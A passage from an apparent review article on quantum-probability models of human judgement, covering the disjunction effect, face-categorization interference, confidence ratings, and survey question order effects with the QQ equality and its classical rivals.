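Cooperating looks better if *r* is above two thirds. Once the player knows the opponent's move, there is nothing left to influence, and defecting looks better again. This calculation uses only ordinary probability. The sure-thing principle, as Jeffrey and Pearl restricted it, does not apply here, because the player feels that their choice affects the opponent's move. Unlike the freely chosen middle rate, the calculation predicts that players who don't know the opponent's move will cooperate less often as the reward for mutual cooperation falls.

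Researchers could test Nasu and Maruyama's model by asking uninformed players how likely they think the opponent is to defect, and comparing the choices of players who are sure with those of players who are not. However, stating an expectation may change the choice that follows.

### Guessing the opponent's move

Some experiments study how asking players to predict an opponent's move affects their own. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, asked players what they believed the other player would do, instead of telling them. Croson found a disjunction effect in Shafir and Tversky's Prisoner's Dilemma, in an asymmetric version of it, and in a game that posed no dilemma. Pothos and Busemeyer give average rates for the first two experiments. Players defected 67% of the time if they had guessed that the opponent would defect, 32% if they had guessed that the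 opponent would cooperate, and 30% if nobody had asked them to guess.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens state that their argument does not cover experiments in which players guess the opponent's move. A player who guesses learns nothing new about the opponent, so the usual reason for behaving differently is missing. The disjunction law does not apply either, because the players who guessed "defect" and those who guessed "cooperate" are different people, and no player's choice was recorded under both guesses.

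The relevant comparison is between everyone who guessed and everyone who did not. The guessers' overall defection rate is an average of 67% and 32%, weighted by how many made each guess. It is about 50% if half guessed "defect" and about 36% if one in ten did. Any clear difference from the 30% among players who did not guess is an interference effect. Such an effect would rule out a Bayesian model, but not a classical model in which guessing makes players think harder about the opponent's temptation to defect.

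Croson's figures, unlike the others, also nearly satisfy a requirement of the simplest quantum model. In that model, belief and action are incompatible questions with a single axis for each answer, so the defection rates after the two beliefs must add up to 100%. Pothos and Busemeyer rejected the model because the data strongly violate this requirement. Shafir and Tversky's informed rates add up to 181%, while Croson's add up to 99%. One match between averaged percentages may be a coincidence, but the contrast is a further reason not to treat a guess as equivalent to knowledge.

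More recent quantum work relies less on the original three rates. *Explaining Interference Effects in Prisoner Dilemma Games* covers five findings, including the disjunction effect, the influence of predictions on actions, question order effects and the effects of non-binding promises. It describes eight quantum models, so the range of findings is impressive only to the extent that a single model has to account for several of them.

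Tesař (2020), in *A quantum model of strategic decision-making explains the Disjunction effect*, argues that existing results do not allow a test of the quantum models without adjustable parameters, and offers a simple model and a new experimental design that allows one. The approach, explained in Tesař's *Quantum model of strategic decision-making based on the incompatibility of different views*, treats a player's own perspective and the opponent's as incompatible. Tesař's *How do the social norms and expectations about others influence individual behavior* (2016) applies a model of the two perspectives from what players expect of others to what they do themselves, and back.

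## How a first judgement changes a second: faces, confidence and ratings

Several experiments test for interference by comparing a decision that people make on its own with the same decision made just after another judgement, such as a guess about an opponent's move. This is a more direct test than telling people an outcome, because making a judgement gives them no new information. A Bayesian model therefore cannot explain a difference between the two decisions.

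### Classifying a face before acting

Townsend and colleagues introduced the best-known task of this kind in 2000. Participants see photographs of men's faces, some narrow with thick lips and some wide with thin lips. In some trials they say whether the man is "good" or "bad" and then choose to attack or withdraw. In others they only choose an action. The computer labels 60% of the narrow faces bad and 60% of the wide faces good. It then rewards attacks on 70% of the bad men and 30% of the good ones, so attacking a narrow face pays off with probability

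0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

The best policy is therefore to attack every narrow face and withdraw from every wide one. Classifying the face first should make no difference, because participants base the classification on the same face.

Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2009), in *Empirical comparison of Markov and quantum models of decision making*, report that 38 of Townsend's 138 participants attacked narrow faces at significantly different rates in the two kinds of trial. For wide faces, 34 did. Chance would produce about seven. Townsend's team published only the test statistics, which do not show whether classifying made people attack more or less, so Busemeyer and colleagues ran the task again with 26 students:

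| Face | Classified as good | Attacked after "good" | Attacked after "bad" | Attacked in total after classifying | Attacked when only deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 17% | 41% | 63% | 59% | 69% |
| Wide | 84% | 35% | 52% | 37% | 39% |

For narrow faces, the gap between 59% and 69% was significant (p = 0.018), and 20 of the 26 students showed a difference in that direction. Students attacked more often when they only had to decide (69%) than when they had just called the face bad (63%), so no weighted average of 41% and 63% can reach the decision-only rate.

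Another result from the same experiment makes the gap harder to interpret. In half of the trials in the first six blocks, students chose an action first and classified the face afterwards. No earlier answer could have affected those choices, yet the students attacked only 60% of the narrow faces. Busemeyer and colleagues, following Townsend, suggest that students who knew they would have to classify the face did so silently before acting. This is plausible, because trials of each type came in runs of 17. But the decision-only trials all came in the seventh and last block, so a late change in behaviour would have produced the same gap. The researchers saw no systematic change over the first six blocks, which makes a late change less likely but does not rule it out.

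Wang and Busemeyer (2016), in *Interference effects of categorization on decision making*, repeated the task in three larger experiments with 721 students in all. They found a smaller effect for narrow faces. The rates below leave out students who classified every face of a type in the same way:

| Experiment | Students | Reward rate | Attacked after "bad" | Attacked when only deciding | Interference effect |
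|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 169 | 70% | 58% | 59% | 4 points |
| Second | 286 | 70% | 61% | 60% | 4 points |
| Third, group 1 | 129 | 60% | 66% | 62% | 3 points |
| Third, group 2 | 137 | 80% | 75% | 64% | 0 points |

Across the first two experiments, the average effect was 3.5 percentage points for narrow faces, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 5.3. For wide faces it was 0.8 points, and the interval included zero. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky repeated the second experiment with 18 people and found an effect of 11 points for narrow faces and none for wide ones.

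The effect for narrow faces is therefore probably real, though small, and it vanished when rewards were more predictable. In the 2009 data, the attack rate for decisions alone lay outside the range between the rates after "good" and after "bad", but this did not clearly recur. In the second and third experiments it lay between the two, so a weighted average could in principle produce it. However, the weights would have to be odd. In the second experiment, students would have had to judge about 96% of narrow faces bad when they weren't asked to judge them, compared with 76% when they were.

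The decision-only trials again came in later blocks than the classification trials they were compared with, so practice might have brought students closer to the best policy. But in that case they should also have attacked fewer wide faces, and they did not.

In the second and third experiments, Wang and Busemeyer added trials in which the computer told students the man's category before they acted. With a 70% reward rate, students attacked narrow faces 3 percentage points more often when they only decided how to act than when they were told the category, and wide faces 3 points less often. Ordinary averaging can explain this. The computer labelled 60% of narrow faces bad, while students labelled 76% of them bad, so the overall rates weight the two categories differently.

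Other pairs of judgements have shown interference, but not always in the same direction. Wang and Busemeyer describe a study by Di Nunzio, Bruza and Sitbon in which online workers judged whether news articles were about shipping, with or without first judging whether they were about crude oil. Judging crude oil first lowered the share of "shipping" answers among ordinary workers and raised it among workers the website ranked as "masters".

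### Fitting a phase

The interference term in the quantum account has an adjustable angle θ, the phase between the two routes to a decision. In the 2009 data for narrow faces, the route through "bad" has probability 0.83 × 0.63, or 0.52, and the route through "good" has probability 0.17 × 0.41, or 0.07. To match the 69% who attacked without classifying, the angle must satisfy

cos θ = (0.69 − 0.52 − 0.07) / (2√(0.52 × 0.07)) ≈ 0.26

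which makes θ about 1.31 radians, or 75 degrees. A suitable angle would have existed for any attack rate between about 21% and 97%, so the match is no evidence for the model.

For wide faces, the interference is close to zero, so a phase close to 90 degrees fits it. The simplest quantum model still fails for these faces because, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it requires the rates after the two beliefs, here "good" and "bad", to add up to 100%. They add up to 104% for narrow faces, which is close, but to only 87% for wide faces. No phase can correct this, because the phase affects only the trials in which nobody classifies the face. The model also requires the same attack rate after "bad" for both types of face, since the answer erases everything else about the state. The observed rates were 63% for narrow faces and 52% for wide faces.

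### The belief-action entanglement model

To avoid these restrictions, Busemeyer and colleagues adapted the four-amplitude model of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each amplitude now stands for a combination of a category and an action, such as "bad, attack". As before, one rotation favours the action with the higher payoff, and a second, of strength γ, aligns beliefs and actions. After the second rotation, the amplitude for "bad, attack" is no longer the product of one amplitude for "bad" and another for "attack". Physicists call such a state entangled, and the model is called the belief-action entanglement model.

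In the 2009 version, Busemeyer and colleagues set γ to zero for wide faces, which removes all interference, and to 0.96 for narrow faces. For each type of face, they needed three adjustable numbers to fit four percentages, a fit they called "not very impressive". They had no explanation for the difference between the faces.

In 2016, Wang and Busemeyer proposed a model that keeps γ the same for both types of face and lets the appeal of attacking vary instead. In their fit to the second experiment, attacking a narrow face has a value of 0.31 if the man seems bad and −0.12 if he seems good. For a wide face, the values are 0.27 and −0.27. Interference disappears when the two values are equal and opposite, as they are for wide faces. For narrow faces, the sum of the values is positive, and so is the interference. They suggest that stereotypes make people feel more justified in attacking a face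 of the "bad" type.

The stereotype explanation is reasonable, but the model does not predict the absence of interference for wide faces. Wang and Busemeyer guaranteed that absence by requiring the two values for those faces to be equal and opposite. *An evidential dynamical model to predict the interference effect of categorization* raises the related objection that the modeller defines the degree of entanglement artificially.

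Wang and Busemeyer compared the quantum model with a Markov model, each with five parameters. They fitted both to the 12 percentages from the second experiment, then used the same parameter values to predict 24 percentages from the third. The Markov model fitted the second experiment more closely, with a typical error of 0.024 compared with 0.061 for the quantum model, but its predictions for the third were slightly less accurate (0.068 compared with 0.058). Only the quantum model produced interference after students had classified a face themselves, but it also predicted a 2-point effect in the 80% reward group, where there was none.

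The quantum model's small advantage in prediction came entirely from the 60% reward group. Calculated from the published percentages, its typical error there was about 0.04, against 0.09 for the Markov model. In the 80% group, the quantum model's error was about 0.07 and the Markov model's about 0.03. The quantum model multiplies the value of attacking by the reward rate, which rises only from 0.6 to 0.8 between these groups, while the Markov model uses the odds of a reward, which rise from 1.5 to 4. Students behaved much the same at 60% as at 70%, which favours using the rate, but a classical model could use it too.

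Wang and Busemeyer also prove that no Markov model can produce interference in this task if the chances of moving from one state to another are the same whether or not the person has just classified the face. The proof does not cover classical models without that condition. Busemeyer and colleagues had already acknowledged that a Markov model could fit the results if it had an extra hidden state that people enter only when nobody asks them to classify the face. They did not pursue this model because it could fit any pattern of results in the experiment.

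### A classical model of second thoughts

*A comparison of quantum and multinomial processing tree models of the interference effect* (Fisher, Houpt and colleagues, 2022) gives a classical explanation with more psychological content. In a processing-tree model, a person goes through a series of steps, each with a fixed probability, and the probability of a response is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it. In this model, the person classifies the face, silently or aloud, then keeps or reverses that classification, and then chooses an action.

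Fisher and colleagues assume that people who have said aloud that a narrow face is good are more likely to keep that classification than people who have only thought it. Let *j* be the share of narrow faces that people first classify as bad, *c* the usual probability of keeping a classification, and *c*′ the higher probability after saying "good". If *a*_bad and *a*_good are the attack rates after the final classification, everything else cancels and the interference effect is

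(1 − *j*) × (*c*′ − *c*) × (*a*_bad − *a*_good)

All three factors are positive, so people attack more often when they only decide than when they first judge the face aloud. Some of those who silently judge the face good change their minds and attack, whereas people who have said "good" tend to stick to that judgement. For wide faces, the model assumes that speaking makes no difference, so there is no interference.

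The attack rates from trials in which the computer gave the category show how large the effect could be. In the second experiment, students attacked 69% of narrow faces that the computer called bad and 40% of those it called good. They attacked 61% of those they had called bad themselves, which implies that they kept about 72% of their classifications. Even if they always kept a spoken "good", the effect would be 0.24 × 0.28 × 0.29, or about 2 percentage points, compared with the observed effect of about 4. Fisher and colleagues report that their model and the quantum model fit the data about equally well overall.

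They also examined how many patterns of results each model could produce. The task gives four comparisons, one for each combination of two types of face and two ways of settling the category. Each comparison can show positive, negative or no interference, so there are 81 possible patterns. The processing-tree model and the quantum model with Wang and Busemeyer's restriction can produce the same 27, while the quantum model without the restriction can produce all 81. The restricted quantum model's predictions are concentrated on fewer of the 27, which makes it somewhat less flexible than the processing tree.

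The extra assumption about spoken classifications is also a weakness, because Fisher and colleagues justify it from the same data. Students attacked 37% of the narrow faces they had called good and 40% of those the computer called good, and Fisher and colleagues take the lower rate as a sign of greater certainty. Their model also has a separate number for each attack rate, so it cannot predict what happens when rewards change. The model still shows that the interference effect in the face task does not rule out classical models. It also implies that people who classify a face aloud should be less willing to change their minds than people who classify it silently, which could be tested.

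### Choices and later confidence

Kvam, Pleskac, Yu and Busemeyer published a more tightly controlled experiment in 2015. *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* (Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac, 2019) describes its design. Nine people each completed more than 2,500 trials in which they watched a cloud of moving dots. Between 2% and 16% of the dots moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved at random. After half a second, a tone sounded. In some trials the participant then chose left or right, and in others they made a response that the experimenters had fixed in advance. The dots kept moving, and up to 1.5 seconds later the participant rated their confidence on a scale from 0 (certainly left) to 100 (certainly right). Because both conditions required a response at the tone, responding alone could not explain a difference in later confidence.

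Classical and quantum random walks lead to different predictions. In the classical walk, belief is always at one point on the scale, and the evidence pushes it up or down. Choosing "right" reveals that the point is in the upper half but does not move it. The ratings of people who made a choice, pooled across both choices, should therefore match the ratings of people who made no choice. In the quantum walk, amplitude spreads over the whole scale. Choosing "right" removes the amplitude in the lower half, which would otherwise have spread and combined with the rest, so the later ratings change.

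Making a choice first changed the later confidence ratings, and this interference effect was significant for the group and for six of the nine participants. A Bayesian comparison of models with equal numbers of parameters favoured the quantum walk for seven participants. According to *On the use of discrete-time quantum walks in decision theory*, an earlier choice could either strengthen or weaken later confidence, depending on the delay. Nine people are too few to show how common the effect is, but the large number of trials makes each person's results informative.

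The classical prediction holds for every Markov model in which only the dots determine how belief moves after the tone, but not if choosing changes how people use later evidence. Someone who has just chosen "right" might pay more attention to dots moving right, or stop watching closely, and a classical walk with such a bias would also show interference. The quantum walk also makes the questionable assumption that "left" and "right" are the two halves of the confidence scale. *On the use of discrete-time quantum walks in decision theory* points out that choosing a direction and rating confidence are different tasks.

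In a 2019 paper, Busemeyer and colleagues tested whether a rating disturbs a later rating in the same way. Eleven people each completed about 1,000 trials, giving a rating at 1.5 seconds and, on some trials, an earlier one at half a second. The earlier rating made a significant difference to the later one only for the hardest displays, in which 2% of the dots moved together (test statistic 38.0, threshold 33.9). The researchers had suggested beforehand that a rating might commit people less than a choice does, which would explain a weaker effect. That explanation would also fit a classical account in which commitment causes the interference.

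Busemeyer and colleagues then fitted both walks to two conditions and used them to predict a third. The quantum walk predicted better at all four levels of difficulty, including those with no significant interference. At those levels, its advantage probably came from other features, such as how widely it spreads the ratings. The researchers concluded that an accurate model needs features of both walks.

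Kvam, Busemeyer and Pleskac (2021) examined such a combined model in *Temporal oscillations in preference strength provide evidence for an open system model*. In two experiments, they found that the average strength of people's preferences rose and fell over time. A simple classical walk does not predict this, because steady evidence moves its average in one direction.

### Ratings for oneself and for friends

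*Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements measured by rating scales* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2016) tested the two kinds of walk on opinions. In the study, 131 students watched 12 public health announcements and rated, from 1 to 9, how effective each was for themselves and for their friends, with the two questions in random order. They rated the announcements as more effective for themselves, by 0.50 points when they answered for themselves first and by 0.23 when they answered for their friends first. The difference between these gaps was significant (p = 0.0002).

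Both models started at the middle of a scale with 99 positions and moved to a rating for the first question, then from there to a rating for the second. Each had five adjustable numbers. When Wang and Busemeyer fitted both question orders together, the quantum walk accounted for 90% of the variation in how often each pair of ratings occurred, and the Markov walk for 54%. Both models differed from the data by more than chance would explain. When they fitted each order separately, the Markov walk accounted for 92% of the variation in each.

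The equations suggest why the Markov walk fails. Students used the whole scale, so the first step has to carry them far from the middle. Their second rating was usually close to their first, so the second step has to be short. But the model uses the same step for each question, "myself" or "my friends", in either order, so each step would have to be long when its question comes first and short when it comes second. The quantum walk avoids this problem because it reverses the first step before taking the second. If the two steps are similar, the reversal and the second step nearly cancel, and the second rating stays near the first.

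A classical walk could produce the same result if the step from an existing opinion were shorter than the step from no opinion. Wang and Busemeyer propose a similar change, in which the walk partly returns to its starting point before the second question, but this would need one more parameter. Their comparison is therefore evidence against one particular Markov walk and provides little evidence about interference.

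The quantum walk also captures very little of the order effect. It predicts a gap between the ratings for oneself and for friends of 0.11 in one order and 0.08 in the other, a difference of 0.03, while the observed difference was 0.27. Its success comes mostly from reproducing how closely the two ratings agree.

In *Comparing Markov and quantum random walk models of categorization decisions*, Epping and Busemeyer (2021) later compared the two walks on ratings of how likely an item was to belong to a category. The quantum walk did notably better for one type of category, where the order of the ratings mattered. Its advantage was smaller for the other type, where the order effects were not significant.

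## Question order effects and the equality the quantum model predicts

The quantum model predicts that the share of people who give matching answers to two yes-no questions, yes to both or no to both, is the same whichever question comes first. Researchers can test this prediction, called the QQ equality, with any poll that asks the two questions in both orders.

The best-known example is a Gallup poll of 1,002 Americans on 6 and 7 September 1997. It asked whether President Bill Clinton was "honest and trustworthy", and asked the same about Vice President Al Gore. Half the sample heard Clinton's name first and half heard Gore's. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the answers of the 879 people who said yes or no to both questions:

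| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.2% |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Clinton no, Gore yes | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |

Clinton did better when the question about him came second, with 59% of respondents calling him honest instead of 53%. Gore did worse when his came second, falling from 76% to 67%. A chi-squared test on the underlying counts gives p = 0.02, so the order effect is probably not due to chance.

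### Four types of order effect

In a 2002 review, David Moore used four Gallup polls to distinguish four types of question order effect. The table shows the share who said yes to each question when it came first and when it came second, again leaving out people who gave no definite answer.

| Type | Question | Came first | Came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Is Clinton honest? | 53% | 59% |
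| | Is Gore honest? | 76% | 67% |
| Contrast | Is Newt Gingrich honest? | 48% | 41% |
| | Is Bob Dole honest? | 69% | 71% |
| Additive | Do many white people dislike black people? | 42% | 54% |
| | Do many black people dislike white people? | 46% | 56% |
| Subtractive | Should Pete Rose be eligible for the Hall of Fame? | 66% | 54% |
| | Should Joe Jackson be eligible for the Hall of Fame? | 48% | 36% |

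In a consistency effect, the two ratings are closer together when each question is asked second than when each is asked first. In a contrast effect they are further apart, as they were for the Republican politicians Gingrich and Dole in 1995. An additive effect raises the "yes" share of whichever question comes second, and a subtractive effect lowers it. The evidence for the contrast example is the weakest of the four. A chi-squared test on its counts gives p = 0.22, so chance alone could have produced the effect.

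The quantum model can produce all four types of order effect. The type depends on how well the state's projections onto the two "yes" answers line up. Wang and Busemeyer measure this with an index that runs from −1 to 1, and interpret it as the similarity of the two questions. Calculating the index requires data from both orders, so it can describe the type of effect but not predict it. The index can be calculated from either of the two order effects, and under the model, both calculations must give the same value. For Clinton and Gore they give 0.840 and 0.842.

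### Order effects in twelve countries

Survey researchers knew about order effects long before quantum modellers studied them. In a 1948 survey, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters when asked that question first, but 73% said so when first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two other classic order effects still occur, with 25,640 respondents in 12 countries.

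Their first experiment asked whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns. In 1947, support for business spending rose from 13% to 24% when the union question came first, and support for union spending fell from 23% to 16% when the business question came first. The usual explanation is that people follow a norm of even-handedness, so after granting or refusing a right to one side, they feel they should treat the other side the same way. If so, the effect should occur only where people already favour one side.

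The results mostly fit this explanation. Respondents in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain favoured unions, and their support for business spending rose by 4 to 6 percentage points when that question came second. Respondents in Denmark and Taiwan favoured businesses, and their support for union spending rose by 5 points when that question came second. Neither order effect appeared in the Norwegian, Swedish and two German samples, where respondents had no clear preference. Iceland was an exception. People there favoured businesses, but their support for unions did not change, and their support for businesses rose further.

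The second experiment asked whether abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children, and whether it should be legal if the baby is likely to have a serious defect. In 13 of the 14 samples, support in the first case was 3 to 21 points lower when the question about a defect came first, although the drop in one of the two American samples fell just short of statistical significance. Only Japan showed no drop. Support in the case of a defect hardly depended on the order.

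One explanation is contrast, in which wanting no more children seems a weaker reason for abortion after a stronger one. But the effect also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people supported abortion about equally for either reason when they were asked about it first. Stark and colleagues suggest that yes-no answers may be too coarse to show that Scandinavians found one reason more compelling.

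The surveys establish that order effects occur in many countries and depend on the topic and on what people already think. Tull and Ozawa showed that these effects rule out Bayesian models but not all classical models.

### Deriving the QQ equality

The QQ equality follows from the geometry of projections in a few lines.

Let *P* be the projection onto "yes" to question A, and *Q* the projection onto "yes" to question B. Let 1 be the operation that leaves the state unchanged, so the projection onto "no" to A is 1 − *P*. In a product such as *QP*, the operation on the right acts first, so *PQ* and *QP* may differ. Repeating a projection has no further effect, so *PP* = *P* and *QQ* = *Q*.

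The expected value of an operation, written with angle brackets, is the inner product of the starting state with the result of applying the operation to it. If A comes first, the probability of two yeses is the squared length of the state after *P* and then *Q* have acted. A squared length is the inner product of a vector with itself, and a projection can move from one side of an inner product to the other. Therefore

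yes to both: ⟨*PQQP*⟩ = ⟨*PQP*⟩

The probability of two noes has the same form, with 1 − *P* and 1 − *Q* in place of *P* and *Q*. Multiplying out gives

no to both: ⟨(1 − *P*)(1 − *Q*)(1 − *P*)⟩ = ⟨1 − *P* − *Q* + *PQ* + *QP* − *PQP*⟩

When the two lines are added, *PQP* cancels:

matching answers: ⟨1 − *P* − *Q* + *PQ* + *QP*⟩

Asking B first swaps *P* and *Q*, which does not change this expression. The share of matching answers must therefore be the same in both orders, although the shares of "both yes" and "both no" may change. In the Clinton and Gore poll, 77.9% of respondents gave matching answers when asked about Clinton first, and 77.5% did when asked about Gore first.

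The derivation works in any number of dimensions. Respondents may also differ in their starting states and in the angles between their axes, because if the equality holds for each person, it holds for the average. The simplest quantum model, which has a single axis for each answer, requires a symmetry that the poll violates. Of those who had just called Clinton honest, 92% said the same of Gore, but only 74% of those who had just called Gore honest said the same of Clinton. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, derived a wider set of such requirements and found that existing data violated them. The equality therefore supports only models in which an answer covers several dimensions.

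The derivation also assumes that each question has exactly two answers. Vanderbilt University's *The Quantum Question Equality* notes that the result is unlikely to extend to more than two answers or questions. In the Clinton and Gore poll, about 12% of the sample gave no definite answer to at least one question, and leaving them out is harmless only if the same kinds of people would have dropped out in either order. In the poll on racial hostility, respondents chose between "only a few", "many" and "almost all", and the analysis merged the last two into a "yes". If choosing one of three answers projects the state onto that answer, the equality no longer follows.

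### The survey tests

Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on Moore's four polls and on two laboratory experiments of their own. One experiment repeated the questions about racial hostility. The other asked about affirmative action (programmes that favour disadvantaged groups) for racial minorities and for women.

In the table below, the size of an order effect is the sum of the changes, ignoring direction, in the two kinds of matching answer or in the two kinds of non-matching answer, whichever is larger. For Clinton and Gore, "both yes" rose by 7.3 points and "both no" fell by 7.6, a total of about 15 points. The last column gives the change in the total share of matching answers when the order is reversed, which should be zero if the equality holds. Its 95% margin of error is calculated from the published test statistics.

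| Questions, in their first order | People | Size of order effect | Matching answers, this order | Matching answers, reversed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, Gore | 879 | 15 | 77.9% | 77.5% | −0.3 ± 5.5 |
| Gingrich, Dole | 814 | 9 | 59.7% | 59.4% | −0.3 ± 6.8 |
| White hostility, black hostility | 945 | 22 | 82.1% | 80.2% | −1.9 ± 5.0 |
| Rose, Jackson | 968 | 25 | 65.8% | 81.0% | +15.1 ± 5.6 |
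| White and black hostility, laboratory | 224 | 38 | 64.7% | 72.2% | +7.6 ± 12.2 |
| Affirmative action, laboratory | 224 | 12 | 79.7% | 84.0% | +4.3 ± 10.1 |

Five of the six results are consistent with the equality. The polls on Clinton and Gore and on racial hostility are the most informative, because the order effects were large and the changes in matching answers were close to zero. The laboratory experiments are too small to be strong tests. The first one's margin of error includes a violation as large as the one in the baseball poll.

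Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, extended the test to 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and two laboratory experiments. According to Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014), four of the surveys came from Gallup and 66 from the Pew Research Center, which conducted them between 2001 and 2011.

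The Pew surveys are the fairer sample because the researchers used every one from that decade that had varied the order of two questions, whereas they chose the Gallup polls for their known order effects. Costello and Watts reproduce the results. Across the 66 Pew surveys, order effects were statistically significant (p = 0.0004), while deviations from the equality were not (p = 0.46). Under the equality, the changes in yes-yes and no-no answers should cancel, as should the changes in yes-no and no-yes answers. Across all 72 studies, these paired changes correlated at −0.82, or at −0.73 without the two most extreme studies.

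Wang and colleagues concluded that the results "lend strong support" to the idea that decisions may follow quantum probability. They knew of no psychological principle that would produce the same symmetry, and invited others to find one. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* responds with classical models in which some people repeat their first choice.

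### The baseball exception

The poll on Pete Rose and "Shoeless" Joe Jackson violates the equality. The 15-point change is more than five times its standard error, and no choice of state and projections makes the model fit the data.

Wang and Busemeyer argue that the model should fail here because new information changed the respondents' state between the questions, whereas the derivation assumes that only the first answer does so. Many people knew little about the two players, so the interviewer gave some background on each player just before asking about him. Respondents heard that Rose was ineligible for the Hall of Fame because of charges that he had gambled on baseball games, and that Jackson was ineligible because of charges that he had taken money from gamblers to fix the 1919 World Series.

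Inside Science describes an exception in which the researchers found a third question between the other two. In the 2013 article, this background information came between the questions instead.

The explanation is legitimate, since it follows from an assumption of the proof, but Moore had published the poll more than ten years earlier, so the results were already available when Wang and Busemeyer identified the exception. They suggest that a more complicated quantum model could include the effect of the information, but it would need extra parameters and would lose the advantage of a parameter-free prediction. The exception is still useful because it shows that real polls can break the equality by a wide margin.

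### How much the tests could have detected

A result that does not differ significantly from zero is good evidence for the equality only if the test would probably have detected a violation. In most single surveys it would not. Suppose half of the respondents hear each order and a quarter of all respondents give non-matching answers. A survey of 1,000 people would then have an 80% chance of detecting a violation of about 8 percentage points. For the same chance of detection, the violation would have to be about 9 or 10 points with 651 people and about 4 points with 3,006.

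Most of the order effects were too small to allow violations of that size. A violation cannot be larger than the order effect, as measured in the table, and only 17 of the 72 studies had an order effect above 10 points. Even if order made no difference, the two halves of a 1,000-person sample would typically differ by about 5 points on this measure by chance. Surveys with small order effects would therefore approximately satisfy the equality under almost any theory.

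Pooling the surveys makes the test more sensitive. If 66 surveys of 1,000 people each typically violated the equality by 2 points, a test that added up their squared errors would detect the violations about four times out of five. The Pew result therefore suggests that typical violations are no larger than a few points, but the order effects in most of those surveys were also small.

The correlation of −0.82 is less impressive than it looks, because chance alone would produce a negative correlation rather than zero. The four percentages in a poll must add up to 100, so when one is too high by chance, the others tend to be too low. If 40% of people say yes to both questions and 30% say no to both, in either question order, chance differences between the two halves of the sample will correlate at about −0.53. The observed correlation is still stronger than that.

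The best evidence comes from the 17 studies with larger order effects. Wang and colleagues divided the deviation from the equality by the size of the order effect and found that the ratio was well below 1 in these studies and fell towards zero as the order effects grew. Ordinary sampling error cannot explain large order effects that leave the share of matching answers almost unchanged. The pattern appears to be real for many pairs of attitude questions, though far fewer than 70 surveys provide informative evidence for it.

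### A probable violation and a later test

The abortion experiment is a hard case for the equality, because only one of the two questions showed an order effect. In one of the German samples, with about 1,050 people, these shares said yes:

| | Abortion if the woman wants no more children | Abortion if a serious defect is likely |
|---|---|---|
| "No more children" came first | 80.2% | 91.8% |
| "Serious defect" came first | 59.6% | 91.5% |

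Stark and colleagues give only these totals, not the pairs of answers, but the totals limit what the pairs can have been. When "no more children" came first, 19.8% said no to that question and 8.2% said no to the other, so at most 28.0% can have given non-matching answers. In the other order, at least 91.5% − 59.6% = 31.9% must have done so. The equality requires the share of non-matching answers to be the same in both orders.

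The gap of 4 points is within sampling error, but it is the smallest gap the totals allow. A gap that small would mean that nobody in the first group opposed abortion in both cases, which is hard to believe. It is more natural to assume that people who accept abortion for a woman who wants no more children also accept it when a serious defect is likely. The non-matching shares are then 11.6% and 31.9%, and the equality fails by 20 points. Under the same assumption, it also fails in most of the other samples, by roughly as much as support fell. Stark and colleagues have made the individual answers public, so the assumption can be checked.

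A quantum theorist could reply that the first question changes the meaning of the second. People who have just answered a question about a serious defect may take "wants no more children" to refer to a healthy pregnancy, so the two orders would not contain the same two questions. Stark and colleagues doubt this explanation, partly because the effect was no stronger among more educated people, who should find it easier to adjust their interpretation. If the explanation were correct, the equality would apply only to questions that keep their meaning in both orders, and researchers would have to identify those questions before looking at the answers.

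A later experiment tested a related equality on probability estimates. According to Costello and Watts, Yearsley and Trueblood (2017) asked people how likely candidates were to win their party's 2016 US presidential nomination, given that the candidates had won or lost two primaries. The estimates depended on the order in which people learned the two results. But the estimate after two wins plus the estimate after two losses was, on average, the same in either order.

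This result is weaker evidence for quantum probability than the polls are, because a simple classical rule also predicts it. Suppose people start from an estimate, raise it for each win, lower it by the same amount for a loss in the same primary, and give more weight to whichever result they hear last. The order will then affect each estimate, but the adjustments for two wins and two losses will cancel when the estimates are added, whatever the weights are.

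*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* describes the equality as corroborated in perception and memory tasks as well as in attitudes, though the large surveys concern only attitudes. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer and Wang (2017) tested a different prediction of the projection model by having 325 participants answer one question, then another, and then the first again.

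## Classical explanations of the equality

In the supplement to their 2014 article, Wang and colleagues described two classical models that could produce the QQ equality. People sometimes repeat their first answer in one model, and anchor on it and adjust in the other. They objected that both models satisfy the equality only under narrow restrictions, which could stop the models from explaining the order effects. They asked for a general theory that would account for both the equality and the order effects. Three groups have since offered classical models based on repetition, priming and fixed dispositions.

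### What a classical model has to explain

The equality requires only that the share of matching answers stay the same when the order of the questions changes. Tull and Ozawa call this a partial absence of an order effect, so Bayesian models satisfy it automatically. The equality is informative only when the order does change people's answers, because the changes must then balance. Tull and Ozawa accept that an order effect combined with the equality suggests projection models, but they show that classical models can produce both too.

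Not every classical model satisfies the equality. For example, the two-state mind that flips after answering question B violates it, because its answers always match in one order and never in the other. Tull and Ozawa give a test for models in which nothing is random after the start. The equality holds for every mix of respondents if each respondent gives matching answers in both orders or in neither. Under this condition, a respondent can say yes twice in one order and no twice in the other, which is an order effect, but cannot say yes twice in one order and "yes, no" in the other.

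### Repeating the first answer

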